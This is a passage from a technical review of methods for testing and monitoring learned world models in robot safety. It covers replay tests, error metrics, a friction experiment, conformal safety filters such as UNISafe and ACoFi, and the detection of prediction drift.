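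The multiplier depends on the average predicted cost of 16 imagined attempts at the same task. Each attempt's cost is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. An attempt with a contact probability of 1 for three steps and 0 for the rest has a cost of 3/16, about 0.19, which is within the limit. The policy may still learn to avoid such contacts while the multiplier is above zero, but the constraint does not require it to.

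In simulation, SafeDojo completed tasks without a collision more often than the best competing method, by 8.25 percentage points on average. When the obstacles were in positions not used for training, it was only competitive with the best method without a world model. SafeDojo also had the best average results across five tasks on a real Franka arm. To prepare the world model and safety head, the researchers used 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. This avoids the shortage of failures that makes many safety models too optimistic. The real-robot data had no collisions, so the safety head's training on simulated contact had to transfer to a physical arm.

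## Comparing imagined trajectories with real ones

The tests of cost-limited agents show how often each agent was unsafe, but not how often its model had predicted a safe outcome. Researchers can measure this with a replay test, which compares an imagined trajectory with the real result of the same actions. Berger and colleagues used a replay test to measure position errors in RSSM rollouts, and *Dreamer-SAC* used one on recorded driving.

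### The replay test step by step

1. Choose real start states that the model did not see in training, and encode them. Include states near hazards, because a random sample from a careful agent's recordings will contain few.
2. Choose the actions. They can come from a recording, from altered recordings, or from a policy acting in imagination.
3. Run the model forward under those actions without new images, and save its predicted states, rewards and costs at every step. If the model samples at random, repeat this several times.
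4. Execute the same actions from the same starts in the environment. With recorded actions, the recording already contains the result.
5. Compare the two trajectories at every depth, from the first step to the last.

Recorded episodes make this test easy to run. *CARE-WM* (2026) took one window from each of 100 episodes per task, gave the model three real frames, and let it predict up to 30 model steps, each covering five environment steps. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) used 1,500 expert episodes per task and compared two models on identical windows. Taking the difference between the models within each window removes variation in difficulty between windows, so the test can detect small improvements.

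Replaying recorded actions through a world model tests it only on the kind of behaviour in the recordings, and expert episodes contain few mistakes. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can predict what usually happens next but fail to predict the effect of a different action. Testing this requires executing several different actions from the same starting state.

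In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful robot demonstrations and altered the actions from a chosen moment, for example by overshooting the object or opening the gripper too early. They executed every altered sequence to check whether it failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released world model scored 79 per cent of 484 verified failures as successes. Its scores separated failures from successes no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.497.

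An agent that optimises against its model needs a harder test. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring the exploitability gap, the return the model predicts for a policy optimised inside it minus that policy's real return. They surveyed roughly forty papers on models meant for decision-making and found essentially none that reported this gap. For physical robots, they suggest at least executing the trajectories that the model scores highest.

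The comparison should cover every depth because the better model at 3 steps may be the worse one at 20. *HaM-World* (2026) compares its model with TD-MPC2, another agent that plans in latent space. On a reaching task, HaM-World's squared latent error after 3 steps was 1.28, while TD-MPC2's was 3.34. After 20 steps, HaM-World's error was 14.05 and TD-MPC2's was 3.68. HaM-World had the lower error on all four tasks at 3 and 5 steps, and on none at 20.

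### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent distance | Departure from the model's own encoder states | Hazards that the encoder dropped |
| Decoded image error | Visible mistakes, in the same units for every model | Hazards that cover few pixels |
| Physical state error | Error in metres, degrees or other real units | Anything the tester did not measure |
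| Signed reward and cost error | Whether predictions are too optimistic on average | Opposite errors that cancel out |
| Agreement on failure labels | Missed failures and false alarms | How close a near miss came to failure |

Latent distance needs neither labels nor a simulator, and it works well for tracking one model as its rollouts get longer. It is harder to use for comparing models, because each model has its own latent coordinates. *CARE-WM* and *Traj-LeWM* divide the error by the natural variance of the latent states, but *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) points out that even this normalised error cannot be used to rank separately trained models by physical accuracy. The same limit applies to the HaM-World figures.

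Decoded images avoid the problem of units, but the decoder adds errors of its own, and a missing post still barely changes the total.

Physical errors are easier to interpret, provided the tester looks at the quantities that affect the task. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers in the state affect the task, and the other six describe distractions. They added noise to a perfect model's predictions, mostly to the numbers that affect the task in one version and only to the distractions in the other. The two versions had almost the same total error (0.152 and 0.151), but a planner reached the goal in 37 per cent of episodes with the first and 97 per cent with the second.

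Error measured only on the relevant variables predicted planning success almost perfectly for the artificially noisy models, but not for seven networks that learned from data. The network with the lowest relevant error reached the goal in just 4 per cent of episodes, partly because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. Choosing the right variables is therefore necessary but may not be enough, at least when the error is averaged over typical behaviour.

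For predicted rewards and costs, the sign of the error matters as well as its size. If a model predicts one unit too much cost at one step and one unit too little at the next, its mean signed error is 0 and its mean absolute error is 1. A large absolute error doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates danger. A tester should report both errors, overall and separately for steps where a real violation occurred, since these steps are usually too rare to affect the overall average.

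### How an average can hide danger

Suppose a replay test covers 1,000 steps, of which 20 are unsafe. Model A flags 5 of the unsafe steps and none of the safe ones. It classifies 980 + 5 = 985 steps correctly, so its accuracy is 98.5 per cent. Its recall, the share of unsafe steps that it flags, is 5/20, or 25 per cent.

| | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicts "safe" | 98.0% | 0% | 0 of 980 |
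| Model A | 98.5% | 25% | 0 of 980 |
| Model B | 95.9% | 95% | 40 of 980 |

By accuracy, model A is better than model B, and so is even the model that always predicts "safe". If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, model A predicts an average cost of 0.005 per step when the true figure is 0.020. The error is only 0.015 per step, but over a 1,000-step episode with a cost limit of 10, the model predicts a total cost of 5 and the robot incurs 20.

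Recall can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that flags everything as a failure misses no failures. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the released model scored only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes but 99.7 per cent of real successes as failures, because it gave low values to almost everything. Both error rates are therefore needed to judge a model.

The 15 missed steps could be 15 brief contacts or a single collision that lasted 15 steps. Counting whole events avoids this ambiguity. The sample is also small. Even if the 20 unsafe steps were independent, detecting 5 of them would be compatible with a true recall of about 11 to 47 per cent.

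Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average squared errors were between 0.001 and 0.006 for positions and 0.07 for the number that records whether the agent is carrying the key. At pickup, that number should have jumped to 1, but the model predicted 0.19. The door opens only when the number is above 0.5, so it stayed shut in every imagined future and the planner never reached the goal. The model's total error was no higher than that of models with a 97 per cent success rate. An average could hide errors in predicting a rare collision in the same way, which is a good reason to follow their advice and measure errors at critical events separately.

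### The friction test

Another kind of test changes the physics and checks whether the imagined trajectories change too. Schäfer and colleagues distinguish kinematic models, which continue the existing positions and velocities, from dynamic ones, which reproduce the effects of forces such as friction and contact. They suspected that world models are mostly kinematic, which could be dangerous when friction is low.

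Their measure is the imagined kinematic-consistency error:

iKCE = average over steps of ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²

Here x̂ₜ is an imagined physical state and kin is a simple extrapolation from it. In the main test, the state is the height z and vertical velocity v of a simulated walker's body, and kin assumes constant velocity over a step of 25 milliseconds:

kin(z, v) = (z + 0.025v, v)

If the body is at 1.20 metres and rising at 0.4 metres per second, kin gives a height of 1.21 metres and the same velocity. A model that predicts 1.21 metres and 0.5 metres per second has a squared deviation of 0.1² = 0.01 for that step. Despite its name, this error does not measure how wrong a prediction is, because even a perfect prediction has a deviation above zero when a foot hits the ground and changes the body's velocity.

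The researchers used their standard DreamerV3 agent, trained for one million steps, for the two-legged walker. It received measurements of the body instead of camera images, so the result applies only indirectly to agents that learn from pixels. They set the friction to 13 values between 0.1 and 1.7 times normal and collected 20 rollouts at each. The model received the first five observations from the altered simulator and imagined the rest of a 64-step rollout (1.6 seconds). For comparison, the same policy controlled the walker in the simulator itself.

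The real gait's average reward dropped from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth, and it fell below half its normal level at a friction of 0.2. The imagined score showed no trend across the same range, and its highest value was only 1.32 times its lowest.

Schäfer and colleagues tested for a trend by fitting the score to a power of friction, μ^β. The exponent was −0.220 for real rollouts (95 per cent interval −0.301 to −0.142) and −0.009 for imagined ones (−0.096 to 0.082). A tenfold drop in friction therefore multiplied the real score by about 10^0.22, or 1.66, and the imagined score by about 1.02. (The paper describes the real change as 25 per cent per factor of ten, but that is the change for a factor of e, about 2.7.)

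### What the factor of 180 compares

The paper also reports that the imagined score was far higher than the real one. Its abstract puts the gap at roughly two orders of magnitude, and the detailed results depend on the length of the rollout:

| Steps | Real score | Imagined score | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.000042 | 0.0077 | About 180 |
| 64 | 0.000086 | 0.0026 | About 30 |

Both columns come from the same policy at normal friction. The 180-fold ratio therefore compares how far imagined and real motion depart from constant velocity. It doesn't measure the model's prediction error or the effect of changing the friction.

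A high score is, if anything, evidence against the model imagining kinematically, because a model that only extrapolated at constant velocity would score exactly zero, which is below the score for real physics. Much of the score comes from a jump in the first one or two steps of imagination. Multiplying the averages by the number of steps gives a total of about 0.12 over 16 steps and 0.17 over 64, so roughly three quarters of the deviation occurs in the first quarter of the rollout.

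Slipping changes how the real body moves, so a model that reproduced slipping should show a similar change. The model's response was flat, which is better evidence that it did not account for friction than that it deserves the label "kinematic".

### How well the flat response holds up

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Two further training runs gave exponents of 0.031 and 0.038, neither distinguishable from zero. Retraining the actor on 64-step rollouts left the spread at 1.32, so the short training horizon was not the cause. The pattern also appeared when joint angles were measured instead of body height. Adding noise to the joint readings did change the imagined score, so the measure was not insensitive.

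In rollouts of 8 or 16 steps, even the real score showed no clear effect of friction, because slipping takes several footfalls to build up. A test as short as Dreamer's usual training horizon would have missed the difference.

The most important control tests whether missing training data explains the flat imagined score. The original model had trained only at normal friction, so it had no chance to learn what a slippery floor does. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another agent with a random friction in every episode. It walked well across the whole range, but its imagined score was still flat, with an exponent of −0.026. The real exponent was −0.114, with an interval that excluded zero. However, the interval for the difference between the two exponents ran from −0.211 to 0.049, which includes zero. The control is therefore consistent with the main result but does not establish that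 imagined and real rollouts respond differently.

Another weakness is that the five initial observations cover only 125 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the gait, and may contain little information about how slippery the floor is. If so, even an ideal model would have to average over the possible frictions. The mutual-information estimate that Kim and colleagues applied to camera images could help check this, as could giving the model a longer run of real observations.

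The policy also chose its actions separately in the simulator and in imagination, so this was not strictly a replay test. Schäfer and colleagues propose repeating it with fixed actions. If the real walker then fell and the imagined one kept walking, that would be direct evidence of false safety. The present result shows only that, for one body and one type of model, imagined motion after brief observation of a slippery floor did not change as real motion does.

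### When ranking the options is enough

Exact prediction may be unnecessary if the agent only has to choose among a few options. Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) take this view in *DREAMSTEER*, a method for improving a robot policy without retraining it. The policy proposes five short action sequences, and the method adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper. A latent world model imagines the outcome of all 13, and a separate value model scores how much progress each imagined video shows towards the instruction. The robot then executes the option with the highest score. The absolute scores can be inaccurate as long as the best option ranks first.

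To check the model, Cui and colleagues scored short real video clips and the imagined versions produced by the same actions. At a horizon of 10 steps, the Pearson correlation between the real and imagined scores was 0.66 (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.79), and the rank correlation was 0.69. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with that Pearson correlation, the imagined scores would put two randomly chosen clips in the same order as the real scores about 73 per cent of the time.

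With this method, the success rate on unfamiliar objects rose from 23.75 to 66.25 per cent over 80 real trials. Choosing at random from the same kinds of options gave no successes, so the ranking clearly contributed. These trials are stronger evidence than the correlation, which compares clips from different scenes, whereas the robot has to rank options that start from the same scene. The method sometimes failed when different outcomes looked alike from its single camera.

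A model can also rank whole policies well but predict their success rates poorly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that a video model ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates below the real ones. The models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) instead made tasks look easier than they were. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a reference model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true success rates but were 18.3 percentage points too low for the best policy. Correlation does not measure such errors, because it stays the same if every prediction is halved or shifted by the same amount.

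Errors that hide failures are more worrying for safety. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline models imagined completed tasks after failed grasps. According to its fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time.

### Why a hard limit needs more than ranking

Suppose the wheeled robot may take any action whose collision probability is below 0.05, and its model predicts a tenth of the true risk.

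| Action | Reward | True risk | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive through the gap | 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Pass close to a post | 8 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Go around | 5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The model ranks the risks in the correct order, but all three predictions are below the limit, so the robot drives through the gap at six times the permitted risk. A correct ranking would be enough if the robot always took the action with the lowest predicted risk, as a fallback policy does. Even then, the ranking would not show that every available action was too dangerous and that the robot should have stopped earlier.

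A designer who knows that the model predicts a tenth of the true risk can lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and the robot will go around the gap. This works only if the factor is the same everywhere. If the model predicts a hundredth of the true risk in a darker room, the gap's predicted risk is 0.003, which is below the new threshold, so the robot can still go through. Even if the model ranks risks perfectly within each room, there may be no single threshold that works in both. A hard limit therefore requires scores that are comparable across situations. DREAMSTEER does not test for this comparability, and its method does not depend on it.

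The threshold has to be set using real failures, under the conditions in which the agent will use it. Kim and colleagues trained their rice-spill classifier on sequences of three real frames followed by 13 imagined ones, so it learned from the same kind of drifting prediction it would later classify. For robot policies more generally, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets a threshold that limits false alarms and guarantees a minimum rate of early detection, with high probability. Earlier methods guaranteed only the false-alarm rate, which does more to keep the robot productive than to protect its surroundings.

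The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a model that is well calibrated on average may still be poorly calibrated on rare hazards or on the plans the agent selects. The test should therefore include some failures that the agent reached by optimising against its model.

If a model recognises all of n independent failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 failure in 100 would therefore take about 300 real failures with no misses. A simulator can produce these overnight, but a team with one physical robot would have to crash it about 300 times.

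## Detecting drift while the agent is running

A deployed robot may meet conditions that were missing from the recordings used in replay tests, such as a wetter floor, so designers also want a signal that rises when the world model's predictions become unreliable. Researchers have built safety filters on three such signals. Ensemble disagreement is how much several predictions of the next latent state differ. Value inconsistency is the difference between the safety value a filter predicted for an action and the value it calculates after the next image. The prediction gap is the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoder state for the next image, which is the drift after one step.

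Suppose the wheeled robot rolls onto a wet patch that looks dry, and it travels 15 centimetres in one step instead of the usual 10. Five predictors put its next position at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 centimetres ahead. The standard deviation of these predictions is 0.14 centimetres, the same as on a dry floor, because the predictors receive the same latent state and action. After the step, the new image shows a prediction gap of 5 centimetres. Value inconsistency depends on the surroundings. If the nearest post is far away, the learned safety value is about the same at 10 and 15 centimetres, so this signal stays near zero.

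Disagreement among the predictors is the only one of the three signals available before the robot acts, so it works better than the prediction gap when the robot considers driving at an object unlike anything in its data. The predictors may disagree before the robot moves, whereas the prediction gap stays small until something unexpected happens.

### UNISafe: uncertain transitions count as failures

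Seo and colleagues added disagreement to the latent safety filter and called the result UNISafe. They freeze the world model and train five or ten small networks on its recorded transitions. Each network takes a latent state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty score is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

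where H(p) = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes the spread that each network attributes to randomness in the environment. For example, suppose two networks predict positions 2 centimetres apart. If each gives a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, their predictions barely overlap and u is 0.68, close to its maximum of ln 2. If each gives a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, u is only 0.12.

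The score has to cover the state and action together. In the jumping-car example, the model predicted a familiar-looking state from an unfamiliar action, so a check on the predicted state alone would miss the error. Seo and colleagues tested this with a simulated car whose training data never entered the failure area. A filter based on how common each latent state was in the training data recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states. Scoring states and actions together raised this to 87 per cent, and the disagreement score reached 95 per cent.

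To decide how much disagreement is too much, they used conformal prediction on recorded trajectories that they had kept out of training. The block task described below had 100 of these:

1. For each trajectory, find the level of u that 95 per cent of its steps do not exceed.
2. Sort the 100 levels and take the 96th as the threshold ε.

A new trajectory from the same source as the recorded ones has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least 95 per cent of its steps within the threshold. This limits false alarms during familiar behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar behaviour, since the calibration data contain none. Detection is also very sensitive to the threshold. In the car test, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95 to 43 per cent.

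UNISafe then treats an uncertain transition as a failure. The safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ (ε − u) }

where ℓ is the ordinary margin, u is the uncertainty of the transition into z, and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. In the jumping-car example, the jump itself would count as a failure, and landing somewhere safe would no longer help. The safety value carries this penalty backwards in time, so the filter also learns to avoid states from which an uncertain transition is inevitable.

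At run time, the filter overrides the task policy if the proposed action is too uncertain or if the predicted next state has a low safety value. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and waits for a person.

### Blocks and Jenga

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions, with a DreamerV3 agent as the task policy.

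| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Steps overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating randomness | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

UNISafe halved the unfiltered agent's failure rate and still completed more tasks than the ordinary filter. The version in the last row used the plain spread of the predictions, without the subtraction in UNISafe's uncertainty score. It failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, so the subtraction is worthwhile.

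The trade-off between failure and incompletion was less favourable when a diffusion policy trained to imitate successful demonstrations controlled the arm. The failure rate was 0.44 without a filter and 0.51 with the ordinary filter. UNISafe reduced it to 0.15, but the incompletion rate rose from 0.04 to 0.28.

In the hardware test, a robot played Jenga, where it had to take a block from a tower and place it on top without toppling the tower. The training data had 720 trajectories, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with the ordinary latent filter, even though the ordinary filter had a stricter threshold (0.2 against 0.05).

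This is a large difference, but every replay came from a failure, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move. It also doesn't measure whether the robot could still finish its turn. In separate trials, a person steering the arm could tilt and pull blocks freely, and UNISafe intervened when the movements became erratic. Those trials suggest that UNISafe doesn't hinder ordinary play, but Seo and colleagues don't report how often it intervened unnecessarily.

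### When the predictors agree on the wrong answer

Disagreement measures a lack of data about a transition rather than error. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement faded during long imagined rollouts while the error kept growing. The problem affects UNISafe's safety value, which comes from imagined rollouts, more than its one-step check at run time.

Kwon, Delavari and Nam report a related failure in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), a case study of one RSSM agent in the CARLA driving simulator. A probe trained to detect obstacles from encoder states had an AUROC of 0.85 on those states, but on imagined states its AUROC fell steadily to 0.71 after 15 steps. Ensemble disagreement separated obstacle from non-obstacle cases with an AUROC of 0.52, about chance.

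The drop from 0.85 to 0.71 is good evidence that the rollouts were losing obstacles, although some of the drop may come from applying the probe to a kind of state that was not in its training data. The 0.52 is weaker evidence against disagreement, because an obstacle that is common in the training data should cause no disagreement, and so a good uncertainty score could fail this test. Correlating disagreement with the amount of obstacle information lost would have been more informative.

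### Checking the safety value against the next image

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter's threshold according to recent mistakes in its safety value. Their method is called ACoFi. Let Q be the value that the filter predicted for an action. After the action, the encoder processes the new image, and the filter calculates what Q should have been:

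R = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }

Here z′ is the new encoder state and γ is the discount factor (0.98 in the experiments). The inconsistency score is max(Q − R, 0). If the earlier estimate Q is 0.60 and the later estimate R is 0.45, the score is 0.15. If R is 0.70, the score is zero, because only overestimates of safety matter.

ACoFi adds a margin to the threshold for the next action, based on past scores. Adaptive conformal inference sets the size of this margin. It starts with a level, say 0.2, and uses the 80th percentile of past scores as the margin, so that about one score in five should exceed it. After each step, it updates the level:

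new level = level + step size × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the latest score exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. A lower level means a higher percentile, so the margin tends to grow after misses and shrink after a run of hits. One miss cancels four hits, and over a long run the share of misses therefore settles at one in five, even if conditions change.

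Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car reaches goals among fixed and movable obstacles. With a fixed-threshold filter, the car spent an average of 140 of 1,000 steps in states with a negative safety value. With ACoFi, this fell to between 20 and 54 steps, depending on the target. The car reached 1.16 goals per run with the fixed threshold and between 0.80 and 1.32 with ACoFi, compared with 5.92 under the task policy alone, so both filters made it very cautious.

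These figures count violations using the same learned value that the filter uses, so they miss any dangerous state that the value function wrongly rates as safe. The paper reports no collision counts for this task. The method's guarantee has the same weakness, because it limits how often the learned value turns out lower than expected. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee of safety.

### A slippery zone that two signals miss

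Cao and Bansal compare all three signals in *When World Models Lie*. They trained DreamerV3 world models for a simulated car on 1,500 trajectories at normal speed, then added the slippery zone described earlier, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. In the run they illustrate, the car enters the zone at step 10.

UNISafe's disagreement score did not change noticeably and stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no visible difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The wet-floor example suggests that the score may have stayed low because the latent state and action looked normal.

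ACoFi's inconsistency score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so its threshold did not rise in time and the car collided. Cao and Bansal point out that a value function learned inside a wrong model can be perfectly consistent with itself. Their margin may also have contributed, because they trained it only on safe and unsafe labels, whereas Huriot and colleagues used the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which falls faster when the car speeds up. ACoFi might have responded sooner with a distance-based margin, but Cao and Bansal didn't test this.

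The prediction gap rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. A filter using this signal intervened early and steered the car away.

### How well the prediction gap detects a change

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction gap more systematically in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. They trained DreamerV2 agents on video games and simulated robots, changed something in the environment, and measured how long an alarm took to go off.

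One alarm goes off when the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the predicted one exceeds a limit. The alarm computes this limit from the model itself, so no one has to set a threshold by hand. It erases the model's memory and measures how much closer the current image alone brings the model's distribution to the full encoder distribution.

The false-alarm rate was 1 per cent or less in every environment tested. When the cars in the game *Freeway* became invisible, the alarm went off almost immediately. When the friction under a walking robot was reduced, the AUROC was 0.96, but the average delay was 17 steps. This fits the earlier friction test, because a model that imagines normal walking on a slippery floor should make larger errors once the real walker slips. When the damping of a four-legged robot's joints changed, the AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance, and the delays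 averaged 90 and 113 steps. A physical change may affect each prediction too little to be noticeable, even if its effects add up over a long rollout.

### The adaptive radius and the worst-case value

An alarm can stop the robot, but stopping is not always safe. Cao and Bansal instead use the prediction gap to adjust how cautiously the filter judges each action. At every step, their method does the following:

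1. Measure the gap e between the predicted state and the encoder state, and add it to a list of past gaps.
2. Update the level and choose a radius q from the list, using adaptive conformal inference with a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.
3. Predict the next state for the action that the task policy proposes.
4. Search all latent states within distance q of this prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
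5. If this worst-case value is at or below the filter's threshold, use the fallback policy.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.35, the threshold is 0.15, and the value can fall by up to 0.25 per unit of latent distance. With a radius of 0.4, the worst-case value is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, which is above the threshold, so the agent takes the action. If the radius is 1.2 for the same predicted state, the worst-case value is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, and the fallback policy takes over.

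The radius can grow quickly. From a level of 0.2, five misses in a row bring the level to zero, where the formula gives an infinite radius. On a robot that acts 15 times a second, this takes a third of a second. A fixed cap on the radius keeps the search from including meaningless latent states. Cao and Bansal set the cap from recorded trajectories, much as UNISafe sets its threshold, but they use prediction gaps instead of disagreement. The radius starts at the cap, so the robot is most cautious before it has collected any evidence about its model.

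The search is approximate because it follows the slope of the value function and may miss the lowest point. It also slows the method, which needed about 40 milliseconds per step on the real arm, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. That is still within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 control steps per second.

A simple ball in latent space has a further weakness, because equal distances need not correspond to equally plausible outcomes. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) tested a filter that trains against worst-case predictions. When they defined the allowed predictions by distance, the filter classified 79 per cent of safe states as unsafe for a car whose steering reversed at random, and 25 per cent of unsafe states as safe for a car that random disturbances pushed off course. When they used the KL divergence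 instead, all these error rates were below 7 per cent.

The comparison with Cao and Bansal is inexact because Seo and Bajcsy apply the worst case throughout training, where errors can build up, whereas Cao and Bansal apply it once per real step to a finished value function. The two methods also deal with different problems. Seo and Bajcsy fix the set of allowed predictions before deployment, which helps with randomness present in the training data. Their method cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent in a test with a real robot arm serving fried eggs from spatulas with different surfaces. But a fixed set will not grow if the floor is more slippery than anything in the data.

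### The globe, the vase and the tomato

Cao and Bansal tested their filter on the simulated arm that has to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. They ran some tests with the trained model unchanged and others with a deliberate mismatch, which they created by changing how much time the model assumed between steps or by delaying its images by up to four steps.

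Without a deliberate mismatch, the adaptive filter failed least often and succeeded about as often as the others. With a mismatch, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter or ACoFi. UNISafe failed even less often, but it frequently stalled because its disagreement score kept rising above the threshold, and each time the fallback policy took over from the task policy. In the run that Cao and Bansal illustrate, the arm ended up in unfamiliar states from which it could not recover.

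Cao and Bansal suggest that the ensemble disagreed so often because the task involves many kinds of contact and movement. UNISafe's results are consistent with this. More than a quarter of its block-plucking runs with a diffusion policy, which Cao and Bansal also used, were incomplete. Cao and Bansal's adaptive filter also left more tasks unfinished when there was a mismatch. They argue that an unfinished task is better than a toppled vase because the robot can try again. That is reasonable for this task, but not for a car that stalls at a junction, where stopping can itself be dangerous.

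In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato toward a bin, and a throw failed if the tomato landed outside. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. They used the failed throws to test whether a filter could prevent a failure, and the successful throws to test whether it would spoil a good one.

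| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
| --- | --- |
| Same kind of throw as in training | Many with all four filters |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the adaptive filter and UNISafe, few with the other two |
| Images delayed by 10 steps | Many with the adaptive filter, half as many with the next best |

The forceful throw was an unfamiliar action, which UNISafe's state-and-action check was designed to detect. Delayed images look normal, and in the run the paper examines, UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold. This is the clearest evidence that the two signals detect different problems. This evidence doesn't show how often UNISafe would stall on a real arm, because the replayed actions continue whatever the robot does.

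A designer could use both signals, checking disagreement before the action and the prediction gap after it. UNISafe treats every uncertain state as a failure, and unless that rule were relaxed somewhat, the combined filter would stall at least as often as UNISafe alone.

### What the guarantees cover

The prediction gap can be measured only after the agent has taken the step. On the wet floor, the robot has already gone 5 centimetres too far when the gap first appears. The delay is acceptable if the robot still has room to brake, but not if a single step can tip a vase so far that it will fall. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive for this reason and give no formal guarantee of safety.

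Their theorem is about coverage, meaning how often the actual prediction gap stays within the radius. For a run of T steps with the settings of the arm simulation, it gives a probability of at least 95 per cent that

share of steps outside the radius ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

The 0.2 is the target, the 0.1 comes from the cap on the radius, and the last term allows for the time the method needs to adapt. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47 per cent. With the looser settings on the real arm, the limit rises to 62 per cent and the lower bound on the probability falls to 75 per cent. The theorem doesn't restrict when the misses happen, so they could all occur in the last second before a collision.

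The theorem assumes that new trajectories resemble the ones used to set the cap. A filter can break this assumption when it intervenes, because its recovery movements may not appear in those earlier trajectories. UNISafe's threshold has the same problem.

Even perfect coverage would not make the robot safe, because the search looks for the lowest learned safety value within the radius and so finds only dangers to which the value function already assigns low values. If the model never learned that a certain kind of contact topples the vase, every state within the radius may have a high value, and a larger radius would not reveal the danger.

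The prediction gap can also rise for harmless reasons. In one of the tomato runs, it spiked midway because the tomato bounced unpredictably as the arm grasped the dustpan. A background change that affects the latent state could also raise the gap.

Drift detection fails most seriously when the encoder doesn't represent a hazard. The predicted state and the encoder state can then match at every step, as in the cart-and-pole example, so the prediction gap stays at zero. Disagreement, value inconsistency and MEND's plausibility score would also miss the hazard because they use the same latent states.

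## Whether drift comes from missing data or from model design

Detecting drift can let a robot stop in time, but preventing drift requires knowing its cause. If the main cause is missing data, designers should record more of the situations the model gets wrong. If it is the model's design, more data will help only partly, and designers need to change the network or how it learns.

Hansen and Wang make the best case that drift comes from missing data. They argue that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem, meaning that it concentrates in situations the training data rarely include. The best evidence that drift comes from model design is from experiments in which predictions got worse even though the training data covered the same situations.

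### Three hallucinations and their predictors

Like Dreamer 4, Hansen and Wang's 350-million-parameter model consists of a tokenizer and a transformer. They trained it on 200 of the 210 simulated tasks in MMBench2, a dataset they built from 427 hours of video, and held back the other ten for testing.

They trace each type of hallucination to one stage of the model. Perceptual hallucination, such as the wrong maze walls described earlier, comes from the tokenizer. In action-marginalised hallucination, the transformer largely ignores the action and predicts a plausible future that fits many actions. In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer rollout produces an impossible event, such as a ball in *Pong* jumping back into play after a point.

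To find ignored actions, they shuffle the recorded actions among examples and measure the prediction error again. If the error rises by less than 10 per cent, they count the actions as ignored.

They also propose three predictors of hallucination, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- The tokenizer residual measures how much a predicted latent state changes when the tokenizer decodes it to an image and encodes it again. An image unlike the training data should change more.
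- Flow instability uses the fact that the model generates each frame by removing noise in several steps. It measures how much the estimate of the finished frame still changes in the later steps.
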